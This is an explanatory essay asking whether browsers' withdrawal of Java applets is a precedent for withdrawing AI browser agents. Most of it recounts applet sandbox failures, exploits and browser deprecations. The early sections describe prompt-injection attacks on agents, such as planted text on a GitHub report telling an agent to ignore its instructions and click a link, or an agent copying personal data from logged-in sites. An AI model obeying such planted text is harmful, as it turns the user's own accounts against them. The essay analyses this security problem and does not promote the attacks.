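# The withdrawal of Java applets from web browsers as a precedent for AI browser agents

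## Java applets, AI browser agents and the question that links them

Java applets were small programs that a web browser downloaded with a page and ran on the visitor's computer. They appeared with the Java programming language in the mid-1990s. After years of security failures, browser makers stopped supporting them. In March 2026 Oracle, which maintains Java, released the first version without the applet interface. Java itself stayed in wide use throughout.

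AI browser agents, which are much newer, are AI models that read web pages and click, type and buy in a browser on a user's behalf. They too have a security problem. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that in August 2026 researchers turned five of the best-known products against their users with only an email, a calendar invitation or a link. The question is whether the history of applets is a precedent for these agents, that is, whether an industry can give up one dangerous way of using a technology and keep the technology.

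### Java and the applet

Sun Microsystems, which Oracle later bought, developed Java. A compiler translates Java code into bytecode, compact instructions that ordinary processors do not execute directly. A program called the Java virtual machine runs the bytecode instead. Since there are virtual machines for Windows, macOS, Linux and other systems, the same bytecode file runs on all of them. That suited the early web, where the author of a page could not know what kind of computer a reader had.

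An applet was Java bytecode delivered by a web page. A tag in the page named the applet, the browser fetched it from the web server, and a plug-in passed it to the Java virtual machine. A plug-in is separately installed software that a browser loads to run content it cannot handle itself. Most browsers other than Internet Explorer loaded plug-ins through an interface called NPAPI, which dates from 1995. Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*, a farewell from Oracle's Java team, says that most uses of Java in 1996 centered on applets because they could do things that early web pages could not. A typical applet put a chessboard on a page and moved a piece as soon as the visitor dragged it, without fetching a new page.

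O'Reilly's *Malicious Java Applets*, a chapter in a 2001 security book, says that opening a web page was by default enough to run an applet, without the visitor's agreement and often without their knowledge. Java's designers therefore put applets in a sandbox, which was meant to keep a stranger's code away from the user's files and network. But Security Intelligence, a trade publication, complained in 2015 that the browser add-ons themselves, such as Flash and Java, had access to the entire browser session.

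### The browser agent

AI browser agents use large language models. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and respond to the text, and often images, they receive. A model alone can only respond, but it becomes an agent when other software lets its responses trigger actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model calling tools in a loop for a human user: the model picks an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model picks again. A browser agent's tools are those of the browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, written by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser maker Brave, illustrates the step from reading to acting by comparing a request to summarise what a page says about London flights with a request to book a flight to London next Friday.

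The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website's scripts from reading another website's data. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user who has a bank's site and an attacker's site open together. The policy keeps the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's.

In a logged-in session, a website treats whatever the browser does as done by the user. If a signed-in browser orders shoes, the shop charges the account holder, even if another person or a program placed the order. *Open sesame*, a newsletter article from May 2026, compares three products: Perplexity's Comet, which is a complete browser, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex, which are extensions for Google Chrome. The article notes that all three put the agent inside the user's logged-in sessions.

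In a prompt injection, an AI model reads text that someone has planted and wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to post a harmless comment under a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker has written into the report that the agent should ignore its instructions and click a link. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Lawrence (2025) calls an agent that follows the attacker's text a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that uses its authority for the wrong party.

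### Capability and deployment mode

The comparison depends on distinguishing Java from the applet, which are easily confused. Java is a capability, and running it on a server and running it in a web page were two deployment modes, each with its own access, permissions and users. A bank that runs Java on its servers chooses the code and decides what it may access, whereas a browser that ran applets took code from whoever had published the page. Trend Micro's *Oracle Finally Kills Java Browser Plugin* describes how Java rose to fame through applets and became one of the main development platforms, while the plug-in remained a source of security flaws.

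A provider can likewise offer one AI model in several ways. In a chat window, the user types text and gets text back. Through a programming interface, a developer's software sends requests and controls how the replies are used. An agent can also work in a remote browser on the provider's machines, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did in 2025. *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a news report from that summer, contrasts that sandboxed browser with the newer products that put the agent in the user's own browser.

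Those last two overlap, because a user can also sign in to websites from a remote browser. In one attack collected by Christodorescu and colleagues, Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, copied personal details out of a site where it was already logged in. The sites an agent is signed in to seem to matter more than whose machine the browser runs on.

The same AI model can have very different access to a web page depending on the product that runs it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in early 2026, two of which used Anthropic's Claude. As a Chrome extension, Claude read the content of other sites embedded in a page, read passwords that the screen showed only as dots, typed into forms when asked, and could run its own code in the page. In Firefox's AI Mode, with Claude selected as the model, it received the text of the outer page when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, but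 could not act on the page. Firefox imposed those limits, regardless of what Claude's training might have allowed, and the request it composed for Claude did not mention the embedded sites.

Withdrawal means ending a deployment mode altogether. Patching it or asking the user to confirm each purchase leaves the mode in place.

### Earlier comparisons

The security vendor Wiz has come closest to comparing AI browser agents with Java applets. In January 2026, its review of the previous year's attacks, *Agentic Browser Security*, asked whether agentic browsers are "the new Flash". Flash was Adobe's plug-in for animation and video. Lemos (2016), a technology journalist, names Flash and Java as the two most popular plug-ins and regular targets for attackers. Wiz did not decide whether agentic browsers are so full of security holes that people will eventually abandon them, or whether their bugs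 are the growing pains of an early browser that layers of sandboxing will fix. It reported that the research firm Gartner had told corporate security chiefs in December 2025 to block AI browsers for now. Wiz worried that a ban would stifle innovation, and advised those experimenting with the browsers to keep to low-stakes tasks. The review spends only a few sentences on the Flash comparison and does not discuss who ended Flash or how.

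Most other writers have compared the security problems of AI agents to older problems that engineers managed to contain. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likens prompt injection to two older web attacks, one that inserts a malicious script into a page and one that makes a browser send unwanted requests to a site where the user is logged in. Browser makers built effective defences against both, so the security firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, goes further back, to attacks that made a computer run data in its memory as code, and to the processor feature that made those attacks harder. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that several operating-system protections apply directly to agents, and concludes that meaningful progress is within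 reach.

*We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* is gloomier. On Windows 95 any program could do anything to any data, thousands of applications relied on that freedom, and Microsoft solved the problem only by moving everyone to a different operating system over many years. The essay also notes that agents are in a worse position, because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, whereas nobody knows, even in principle, how to design a secure AI model.

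Telescript, a 1994 system from the company General Magic, worked more like Java applets than any other system in this literature. Telescript programs travelled across a network and ran inside a virtual machine, which destroyed any program that exceeded its permit. *Back to the Future* offers Telescript as proof that autonomous agents can be safe. The evidence is weak because the devices did not sell and AT&T closed the network, so attackers never gave Telescript's permits the attention they gave the applet sandbox.

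Christodorescu and colleagues draw the most careful parallel, treating prompt injection as a form of dynamic code loading, in which a running program takes in new code, as browsers do with plug-ins and the scripts in web pages. The usual remedy is to run the new code in a sandbox, with permissions that limit what it can reach. They find that agents do not meet the conditions this remedy depends on. A script normally comes from an explicit web address, while the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. A script sandbox applies its rules the same way every time, while a model trained to rank some instructions above others does so only with some probability. The owner of a website also decides which scripts to include, whereas users give agents vague tasks and want them to pick up further instructions along the way. By their account, attackers are therefore partly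 exploiting a capability that users want.

ActiveX, Microsoft's rival to the applet, let Internet Explorer download and run Windows components. SANS's *Plain English* (2002) grouped applets and ActiveX as "mobile code" and discussed whether companies should let either through the firewall, a debate similar to the one Gartner's advice started. But nobody appears to have compared browser agents with applets or ActiveX at any length, so the comparison here has to start from the two histories.

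### Four conditions for a precedent

In these comparisons the choice of precedent does much of the arguing. Whoever picks the old web attacks has picked a problem that engineers contained, and whoever picks Flash has picked a product that died. To avoid settling the matter that way, it helps to say beforehand what would make the applet case a precedent for withdrawing browser agents. Four things would have to be true of applets, and true again of agents:

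1. The people responsible tried to repair the mode, and the repairs fell short.
2. Somebody was able to switch the mode off.
3. Users had a substitute for what they lost.
4. The danger belonged to the mode more than to the capability.

The rest of the text tests these. All four are matters of degree, and none is obvious in the case of agents.

Failed repair matters because every young technology has bugs, and a few bad years do not show that a design is hopeless. Java's security problems continued after Oracle promised a security push, but applets had nearly two decades before browsers dropped them, whereas browser agents reached the mass market only in 2025. Willison (2025), in the programmer's blog post *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, already expected the entire concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". That December, Willison (2025) used Claude in the browser to find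 a hard-to-find website setting and called the experience very positive, but remained deeply sceptical of the whole category. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these products for now, but they also set out a research programme for making them secure, which suggests that they do not consider the design hopeless.

A switch requires a control point, a component or gatekeeper that every use of the mode must pass through. For applets, this was the browser, which could refuse to load the plug-in. An agent that comes as a Chrome extension passes through Google's extension store. Comet's agent has no such outside gatekeeper within the browser, because the same company supplies both.

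Inside Java now points developers to the jpackage tool, which turns a Java program into something people install like any other application. It is harder to say what would replace a browser agent. Lawrence imagines asking an agent to book a restaurant table, order flowers and send the user's wife a calendar reminder. Cutting off the agent's access to the user's data and accounts would limit the damage it could do, but would also prevent it from doing these tasks.

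The fourth condition is the most contested. If the danger comes from the model, withdrawing one mode of use only moves the danger to another. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* traces the vulnerability to the mixing of trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single context, and describes structural properties that follow "regardless of deployment model", which places the flaw in the capability. The damage, however, depends on the mode. A hidden sentence that spoils a summary in a chat window can cause an agent in a logged-in browser to empty an account. Even if Brave is right about the source of the weakness, the browser may still be where it does the most harm. The argument for withdrawal would then depend on how much of the harm would disappear with the mode.

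## How the applet sandbox worked and why it kept failing

Sun knew that applets were risky. In *HotJava(tm)*, an account of its early browser's security, the company called importing code over a network and running it "an open invitation to security problems" and described several interlocking layers of defence. The sandbox that later failed was therefore a serious attempt, and the way it failed is evidence about whether anyone could have repaired it.

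### From download to execution

Once the plug-in had an applet's bytecode, a component called the class loader turned it into classes, the units that make up a Java program. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996), an early study from Princeton University, explains that Java tagged every class with the loader that had brought it in. The tag let Java tell downloaded code from code on the user's disk. It also kept applets from different sources in separate naming environments, so that one could not pass off its classes as another's. Sun promised in its documentation that Java would always search its own library first, to keep applets from replacing parts of it.

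Next, the bytecode verifier examined the applet's code, since an attacker could have written the bytecode by hand instead of using a proper compiler. The verifier traced every path that execution might take and checked that each instruction would receive the type of data it required. A program that passed could not, for instance, invent a memory address and read whatever was there. A few checks could be done only while the applet was running.

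The Security Manager checked sensitive operations while a program ran. When the program called a library method to do something sensitive, such as open a file, that method was supposed to call the Security Manager first. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues describe the mature form of this check in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*. Each class had a set of permissions. Library classes had all of them, while an applet's classes had few. Java went back through the call stack, the chain of method calls that led to the request, and refused the request if any class in the chain lacked the required permission.

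Java had to check the whole chain of callers because an applet never opened a file directly. It called a library method, which might call another, so a check of the last caller alone would have found only trusted code. The exception was that a library method could perform an action under its own permissions, for example to read a font file it needed to draw an applet's text. The check then stopped at that method and ignored the applet earlier in the chain.

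An ordinary, unsigned applet could not read or write the user's files, start other programs or run native machine code. It could open network connections only to the server it came from and, according to Inside Java, had to ask the user before printing.

Many developers wanted more access than the sandbox allowed, and from Java 1.1 they could sign an applet. A digital signature identifies the code's publisher and reveals any later tampering. When a signed applet started, Java showed the user a dialog. If the user agreed, the applet could do roughly what an installed program could. The signature did not show that the code was harmless, and the user's consent gave little protection if people clicked without reading. Dean and colleagues had already expected users to do this with HotJava's repeated permission dialogs.

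### Why one faulty method was enough

Operating systems usually keep programs apart by giving each its own region of memory, and the processor enforces the boundary. Java ran the applet and the library in the same virtual machine and relied on the rules of the language to separate them. Dean and colleagues note that this made Java easier to embed in other software and made calls across the boundary faster. But the Security Manager was itself an object inside that machine, so code that broke the language's rules could reach it and remove it, which switched off every check at once.

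The sandbox was secure only if the verifier, the class loader, the browser and every library method that performed a sensitive action were all correct, so there was no small core of code that experts could examine and trust. If a programmer forgot to call the Security Manager in one of those methods, the action went ahead. The library kept growing after 1996. By 2016, according to Holzinger and colleagues, the sandbox consisted of more than a dozen mechanisms, dozens of developers had worked on it, and almost none of its original creators were still in charge.

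Holzinger and colleagues collected 87 public exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and found 61 distinct ones that worked. Of these, 56 escaped the sandbox completely, and the others leaked information or made the system unusable. Attackers often had to combine several flaws, but 28 exploits needed only one.

One common type of exploit was the confused deputy, which the previous section described in the context of AI agents. Some library methods would call other methods on behalf of any code that called them, and some sensitive methods took a shortcut by checking only their immediate caller instead of the whole call chain. An applet could therefore call a sensitive method through a library method and get the library's permissions, as 22 of the 61 exploits did. In type confusion exploits, Java treated an object as the wrong type, which gave the applet access to the object's private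 data. Other exploits abused the feature that rebuilds stored objects from a file, which could produce objects in a state that normal code could never have created.

The library also contained powerful internal classes that lacked adequate permission checks. Java protected them mainly by blocking applets' access to them, yet 32 exploits used at least one. The first release of Java 7 blocked access to four groups of classes, and a 2016 release of Java 8 blocked access to 47. Holzinger and colleagues regard that growth as a dangerous trend, since Java had to keep applets away from every group added. Their counts are a better guide to how the sandbox could fail than to what criminals did, because 52 of the 87 exploits came from Security Explorations, a research company that searched for such flaws.

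### The record from 1996 to 2013

The Princeton team examined HotJava and Netscape Navigator 2.0 when applets were less than a year old. They found that an applet could get around the rule about network connections by using a server that supplied false addresses. It could then reach other machines, including those behind a company's firewall. Sun and Netscape issued patches. The team next discovered that an applet could create its own class loader and use it to defeat Java's type rules. This second flaw reopened the hole the patches had closed.

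Dean and colleagues concluded that Java in its current form "cannot easily be made secure", and they expected people to keep finding flaws because of the system's overall structure. They called for a significant redesign of the language, the bytecode and the runtime. They also conjectured that rival systems would have fared no better under the same scrutiny. A 1997 follow-up from Princeton, also titled *Java Security*, reported flaws in Microsoft's Internet Explorer as well.

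The largest infection described here came in 2012. Doctor Web (2012), a Russian antivirus company, reported on 4 April that a malicious program called Flashback had infected more than 550,000 Macs. Hacked websites redirected visitors to pages that loaded an applet, which used a flaw in Java to save a program on the visitor's disk. To count the infected machines, Doctor Web worked out which web addresses they would contact for instructions, registered some of those addresses and recorded the unique identifier that each machine sent. The company sells antivirus software and had an interest in reporting a large number, but Kaspersky Lab (2012), a competitor, also found more than 600,000 infected machines and judged that over 98% of them were probably Macs. Doctor Web's *A chronology of the BackDoor.Flashback.39 epidemic* puts the total above 650,000 by 10 April.

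Oracle had fixed the flaw in February, as Fortune's *Apple closes a trojan loophole after 550,000 Macs are infected* (2012) pointed out. Apple did not release its own update for Mac users until 3 April. The attackers had switched to this flaw in mid-March, after Oracle had fixed it but before Mac users had received the fix.

In August 2012 attackers began using a flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2012-4681, before Oracle had a patch for it. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, explained in its alert *Oracle Java 7 Security Manager Bypass Vulnerability* that the flaw let an applet grant itself permission to run any code. Oracle issued an emergency fix, Java 7 Update 7, on 30 August. US-CERT then added that other flaws reportedly remained. It suggested disabling the plug-in or going back to Java 6, and warned that switching Java off completely could be difficult, especially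 in Internet Explorer.

The same thing happened in January 2013 with CVE-2013-0422. On 10 January US-CERT issued another alert under the same title, saying that it expected researchers or attackers to find more flaws and advising users to consider disabling Java in their browsers until adequate updates were available. A shorter notice, US-CERT's *CERT Releases Oracle Java 7 Security Advisory* (2013), recommended disabling it outright. Engadget's *US-CERT warns users to disable Java in web browsers* (2013) reported that Apple and Mozilla had moved to block the plug-in without waiting for a fix.

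Oracle released that fix, Update 11, on 13 January. It gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, assuming that the user had administrator rights, as was typical on Windows. Oracle said the flaw did not affect Java on servers or in standalone desktop programs. Such desktop programs do not normally run code from untrusted sources, so an attacker could not use an escape from the applet sandbox against them.

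By 14 January, the US-CERT notice recommended disabling Java "temporarily", a word that was not in the 11 January version. The US government presented the advice as a precaution while Oracle worked on fixes, not as a call to give up applets.

### How much of the attack traffic was Java

Three security companies measured Java's share of attacks in these years, but each counted something different. A Weizmann Institute web page quotes Kaspersky Lab's figure for 2012. *Kaspersky Security Bulletin 2014. Overall statistics for 2014* (2014) gives later figures, based on exploits that the company's products blocked on the devices of customers who had agreed to share data. Cisco counted "indicators of compromise" in data from Sourcefire, a security firm it had bought. A Cisco researcher told Kerner (2014), a technology journalist, that this meant attacks whose final payload was a Java exploit. IBM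 counted the exploits that its Trusteer research team observed in a single month.

| Company | Period | What it counted | Java's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, quoted by the Weizmann Institute | 2012 | Attacks through software flaws | 50% |
| Cisco | 2013 | Indicators of compromise | 91% |
| IBM | December 2013 | Exploits observed | 50% |
| Cisco | May 2014 | Indicators of compromise | 93% |
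| Kaspersky Lab | November 2013 to October 2014 | Exploits blocked | 45%, down from 90.5% a year earlier |

These figures vary too much for any one of them to be taken as Java's share of web attacks. But even the lowest figure for 2012 and 2013 is half, a remarkably large share for one piece of software.

*Java under attack* reports that Kaspersky Lab detected more than 14.1 million attacks using Java exploits between September 2012 and August 2013, a third more than in the previous twelve months. The attacks targeted computers belonging to over 3.5 million Kaspersky users. In the same period the Danish firm Secunia, which collects reports of software flaws, listed 161 in Java, up from 51 a year earlier. Most posed no great threat, but the six that Kaspersky considered most dangerous accounted for nearly half of the attacks.

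### Why patches did not stop the attacks

After January 2013, Oracle released further Java fixes within weeks of each other. US-CERT's *Oracle Java 7 Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2013), dated 1 February, covered every version of Java 7 before Update 13, including Update 11, which Oracle had released less than three weeks earlier. US-CERT published another Java alert on 20 February, and on 5 March it warned of one more flaw, which Oracle fixed in Update 17.

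Holzinger and colleagues suggest that this happened because patches often closed only the reported hole and left the underlying weakness in place. An exploit was usually a chain of steps, so an attacker who lost one step to a patch could look for another flaw to replace it and keep the rest. One exploit written for a 2013 release of Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a release of Java 8 that was current in early 2016.

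Users were also slow to install patches. About six weeks after Oracle's June 2013 update, Kaspersky found the newest version on 42.5% of nearly 27 million computers with Java. Old exploits therefore remained useful to attackers. Oracle had patched one flaw, CVE-2012-1723, within days of its announcement in June 2012, but a fifth of the Java attacks that Kaspersky detected in August 2013 still used it. Attacks on CVE-2012-4681 dipped in October 2012, after the emergency fix, but were climbing again by late November.

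Criminals took advantage of this delay by buying exploit packs, collections of ready-made exploits with a control panel. When someone opened a malicious page, the pack checked the visitor's browser and Java version and selected a matching exploit. Kaspersky found prices of $80 to $120 per thousand successful downloads on hacker forums. Portability, the applet's main attraction for legitimate developers, also helped criminals because, as Security Explorations (2016) observed, the same exploit could work on Windows, Mac and Linux.

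People who installed every update could still have several older, vulnerable versions of Java on their computers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against Oracle over this problem. Java was on more than 850 million personal computers. FTC (2015) alleged that Oracle had promised users that updating would make their systems "safe and secure", while the updater removed only the most recent earlier version of Java and never removed versions from before Java 6 Update 10.

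According to the complaint, Oracle had known since 2011 that its update mechanism was inadequate. Internal documents from that year described it as "not aggressive enough or simply not working" and noted that many attacks targeted old versions still on people's machines. Oracle's website advised users to remove old versions but did not explain that the updater would fail to do so. Oracle did not change the updater until August 2014. In its advice to businesses about the case, the FTC added that attackers studied each new patch to find flaws in earlier versions, so each patch also increased the risk to people who had not received it.

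Oracle settled in December 2015, agreeing to tell users during an update if they had outdated versions of Java, to offer to remove them, and to publicise the problem on its website and on social media. The FTC approved the final order after public comment, on 29 March 2016 according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The charge was deception, so the FTC did not have to decide whether the applet sandbox was sound. But the case shows that part of the failure was a distribution problem that had little to do with the sandbox's design and that a better updater could have prevented.

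### What the stricter defaults achieved

Oracle also changed what Java would run. Java 7 Update 10 added a setting to turn off all Java content in browsers. Update 11, the January 2013 fix, raised the default security level from "Medium" to "High", so Java always asked the user before it ran an unsigned applet. From Update 21, in April 2013, warnings pushed developers to sign their applets with a certificate from a recognised authority. Update 51, in 2014, blocked unsigned applets by default, although users could make exceptions.

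Attacks then declined. Cisco counted 54 urgent new Java flaws in 2013 and 19 in 2014, and only one of the ten flaws that attackers used most in 2014 was in Java. The drop was quick, since Java had still accounted for 93% of Cisco's indicators of compromise in May 2014. Kaspersky reported that Java's share of the exploits it blocked halved, falling steadily through the year.

It is hard to establish how much of this was due to Oracle's defaults. Cisco credited the tighter controls and mandatory prompts in Java 8, but also the browsers that had begun to block outdated versions. Kaspersky suggested that Oracle had closed the old flaws and attackers lacked information about new ones. It also reported fewer attacks with exploit packs in general, possibly because police had arrested some of the developers. The US National Vulnerability Database, which includes all reported flaws, listed 309 for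 Java in 2013 and 253 in 2014, a drop of less than a fifth, while Cisco's count of urgent ones fell by almost two thirds. This fits the idea that the defaults mattered, since Java still had plenty of flaws but fewer of them seem to have been useful to attackers.

Kaspersky instead argued that Java was no worse than other software and that criminals concentrated on it because so many people had it. The Princeton conjecture about rival systems is consistent with this view. Popularity probably explains much of the number of attacks, but not why attackers could find an escape year after year. Dean and colleagues had predicted that escapes would keep appearing because of how the system was structured, when hardly any criminals were attacking it.

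The answer on the first condition differs for unsigned and signed applets. Sun originally offered to let any web page run its code on a visitor's computer without asking, because the sandbox would make this safe. Eighteen years of patches did not make it safe, and Oracle in effect stopped relying on that promise when it blocked unsigned applets. In 2014, applets remained available to publishers who were willing to sign their code and users who were willing to approve it. The numbers for this narrower use had fallen for one year, which was too short a record to call it repaired, but there was also no evidence that further repair was hopeless.

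## How browser makers and Oracle withdrew applets

Browser makers were already phasing out applets when Oracle began blocking unsigned ones in 2014. In April 2012 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had started disabling outdated versions of the Java plug-in on users' computers. In 2013 Google announced that Chrome would drop the interface that the plug-in needed. Oracle did not remove the applet classes from Java until March 2026, years after current browsers had stopped running applets. At almost every step, people who still needed an applet had some way to run it.

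| Date | Who | Action | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Mozilla | Blocked outdated Java versions on Windows remotely | Update Java, or choose to keep the old version |
| January 2013 | Apple | Twice blocked the Java 7 plug-in on Macs remotely | Run Java outside the browser, or edit a system file |
| January 2013 | Mozilla | Made Java click-to-play, including the newly patched version | Click to run an applet, or always allow a site |
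| December 2013 | Mozilla | Made every Java version click-to-play in Firefox 26 | The same |
| January 2014 | Google | Blocked most NPAPI plug-ins by default in Chrome 32 (Java already was) | Allow plug-ins on chosen sites |
| September 2014 | Microsoft | Blocked outdated Java in Internet Explorer | Update Java, or use it on internal and trusted sites |
| April 2015 | Google | Turned NPAPI off in Chrome 42 | Turn it back on in a hidden setting or by company policy |
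| Summer 2015 | Microsoft | Released Edge without plug-in support | Use Internet Explorer 11 |
| September 2015 | Google | Removed NPAPI in Chrome 45 | Use another browser |
| March 2017 | Mozilla | Removed all NPAPI plug-ins except Flash in Firefox 52 | Use the extended-support Firefox, Safari or Internet Explorer |
| 2017 | Oracle | Deprecated the Applet API in JDK 9 | Run applets in browsers that still took plug-ins |
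| May 2018 | Mozilla | Removed Java from the extended-support Firefox | Use Safari or Internet Explorer |
| September 2018 | Apple | Removed all NPAPI plug-ins except Flash in Safari 12 | Use Internet Explorer on Windows |
| 2018 | Oracle | Removed the appletviewer tool in JDK 11 | Stay on an older Java release |
| 2021 | Oracle | Deprecated the Applet API for removal in JDK 17 | Compile old code, with warnings |
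| March 2026 | Oracle | Deleted the Applet API in JDK 26 | Stay on an older Java release |

### Remote blocks and click-to-play

Firefox checks plug-ins against a blocklist that Mozilla maintains and can change at any time. Mozilla's *Blocklisting Older Versions of Java* (2012) announced that the list now covered older Windows versions of Java, because attackers were exploiting a flaw that Oracle had fixed in February. Firefox disabled those versions unless the user chose to keep them. At first, the block also applied to a separate, open-source Java plug-in on Linux, and the option to keep Java did not always work. Mozilla acknowledged and corrected these problems. In the comments, office workers complained that they could not update Java because their employers controlled the software. A bank employee described having to guide older customers through the update by phone.

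In January 2013, Apple and Mozilla acted before Oracle had a patch. Apple used XProtect, the Mac's built-in anti-malware system, which could require a minimum version of a plug-in. According to MacRumors' *Apple Blocks Java 7 Plug-in on OS X* (2013), Apple set the minimum to a version that Oracle had not yet released, so every existing copy of the Java 7 plug-in failed the check. Oracle's emergency fix met the requirement a few days later. At the end of the month, Apple blocked the plug-in again by requiring build 22 when the newest was build 21.

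Apple did not explain the second block or warn users. MacRumors' *Apple Once Again Blocks Java 7 Web Plug-in* (2013) suggested that Apple might have acted because of reports that Oracle had fixed only one of two flaws. One reader wrote that the block had stopped a company's finance system and left staff idle. Another wrote that it would lock customers out of BankID, the shared login of Norwegian banks. Rich (2013), in *Apple blocks vulnerable Java plugin*, called the move "draconian, but a good move" and pointed out that it blocked only the browser plug-in, not Java itself. Rich also expected that few complaints would show how few people used Java in the browser, and would encourage Apple to do this again. Apple later disabled more outdated versions in the same way, according to a notice republished by AusCERT (2013), an Australian computer emergency team.

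Mozilla chose a milder measure, click-to-play. The browser shows an empty box where the plug-in's content would be and loads the plug-in only if the user clicks. This stops attacks in which a hacked page silently starts an applet, but not attacks that persuade the user to click. Coates (2013) announced in *Protecting Users Against Java Vulnerability* on 11 January that Firefox would apply click-to-play to recent versions of Java. A week later, after reports that Oracle's patched version, Update 11, was incomplete, Mozilla extended the restriction to it, so users who had installed Oracle's latest update still had to click to run Java in Firefox.

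At the end of January, Mozilla's *Putting Users in Control of Plugins* (2013) set out a plan to make all plug-ins click-to-play except the current version of Flash. The reasons included speed and stability as well as security, since badly designed plug-ins were the main cause of crashes in Firefox. In *Click-to-play plugins*, a message to Mozilla's developer lists, Smith (2013) considered every version of Java unsafe because of its history, even versions without a known exploit. Firefox 26 made all Java plug-ins click-to-play in December, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Notes* (2013). A Mozilla product manager quoted by Linux Today confirmed that every other plug-in stayed on by default for the time being.

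### How Chrome dropped NPAPI

Google took the decisive step on 23 September 2013. *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), a post from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that Chrome would phase out NPAPI over the coming year because the interface had become "a leading cause of hangs, crashes, security incidents, and code complexity". Mobile browsers did not support NPAPI, and the web could now do much of what had once needed a plug-in.

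Google also had figures on how many people would notice. Only six NPAPI plug-ins had been launched by more than 5% of Chrome users in the previous month. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, updated the figures a year later:

| Plug-in | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight (Microsoft's media plug-in) | 15% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Unity (3D games) | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
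| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% |
| Facebook (video calls) | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Google removed NPAPI from Chrome gradually. From January 2014 Chrome blocked NPAPI plug-ins unless the user allowed them, but temporarily exempted popular ones. Java did not get the exemption, because Google had already blocked it by default for security reasons. In mid-2014 Chrome made the block harder to bypass by showing only a puzzle-piece icon that users had to right-click. Chromium's developer guide *NPAPI deprecation* says this change was meant to discourage developers from using NPAPI.

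The exemptions ended in January 2015. In April, Chrome 42 began to treat all NPAPI plug-ins as if they were not installed, so web pages could no longer detect them. Users who needed a blocked plug-in could still turn NPAPI back on in Chrome's settings (The Register, 2015), and companies could do so for their staff by policy. Chrome 45 removed both options in September 2015, about nine months after the original target of the end of 2014. Google had said from the start that the date would depend on usage and feedback.

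The Chrome Web Store, Google's store for extensions, refused new extensions containing NPAPI plug-ins from the day of the announcement, well before Chrome stopped running the existing ones. This kept the number of products that depended on NPAPI from growing while developers of existing products looked for alternatives.

### The browsers that held out longer

Internet Explorer ran Java through ActiveX, so the end of NPAPI did not affect it. Microsoft instead blocked old versions of Java. *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (Microsoft, 2014) justified the change with the company's own data, in which Java exploits made up between 84.6% and 98.5% of exploit-kit detections in each month of 2013. Customers resisted even this limited step. *Internet Explorer to begin blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (Microsoft, 2014) says the feature arrived in August, but Microsoft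 delayed the blocking until 9 September to give organisations time to test it. Microsoft also exempted websites on a company's internal network and any that the company had marked as trusted, where old business applets were likely to be.

Microsoft avoided much of the conflict by leaving applet support out of a new browser, Edge, instead of removing it from an existing one. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) listed ActiveX among the Internet Explorer technologies that Edge would leave out, for the sake of performance, security, simpler code and compatibility with other browsers. Internet Explorer 11 kept ActiveX for business users, as eTeknix's *Microsoft Edge Browser to Ditch ActiveX* reported. Mozilla took the same approach when it launched 64-bit Firefox for Windows without plug-in support, on the grounds that a new version had no existing users to disappoint.

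Mozilla took longer to remove plug-ins for its existing users. In *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015), it promised to remove most of them by the end of 2016, but it did so in Firefox 52, released on 7 March 2017. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2017) list the removal alongside the addition of WebAssembly, a standard for running fast compiled programs in a web page without a plug-in. Firefox's extended-support edition, which many organisations used, kept Java for another year. When that edition dropped Java too, Oregon State University's *Firefox ESR 60* (2018) passed on advice that users of Banner, the university's administrative software, should use Internet Explorer on Windows or Safari on a Mac.

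Safari could still run applets until that September, when Apple removed support for all NPAPI plug-ins except Flash in Safari 12. That left Internet Explorer, which Microsoft has since discontinued, as the last major browser that could run them.

### Oracle's part

In January 2016, Oracle announced that it would deprecate the Java browser plug-in in JDK 9 and remove it in a later release. Chrome had already dropped the plug-in, and Mozilla had set a date for doing so. In *Migrating from Java Applets to plugin-free Java technologies* (2016), Oracle acknowledged that Java could run in a browser only as long as browser makers supplied the interface. It attributed their decision to the spread of mobile browsers, because they wanted their desktop and mobile versions to have the same features. Mobile was one of Google's reasons, but Oracle did not mention security as a motive. It had settled the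 FTC's complaint about Java's security only a month earlier and had little to gain from raising the subject.

OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, records major changes in numbered documents called JEPs. *JEP 289* (2016) deprecated the Applet API, the set of classes programmers used to build applets. JDK 9 warned anyone who compiled code that used those classes, but nothing stopped working. Oracle assured users in *JDK 9 and the Java Plugin* that Java 9 would still run applets in any browser that accepted the plug-in. OpenJDK also promised at least one major release's notice if it ever decided to delete the classes.

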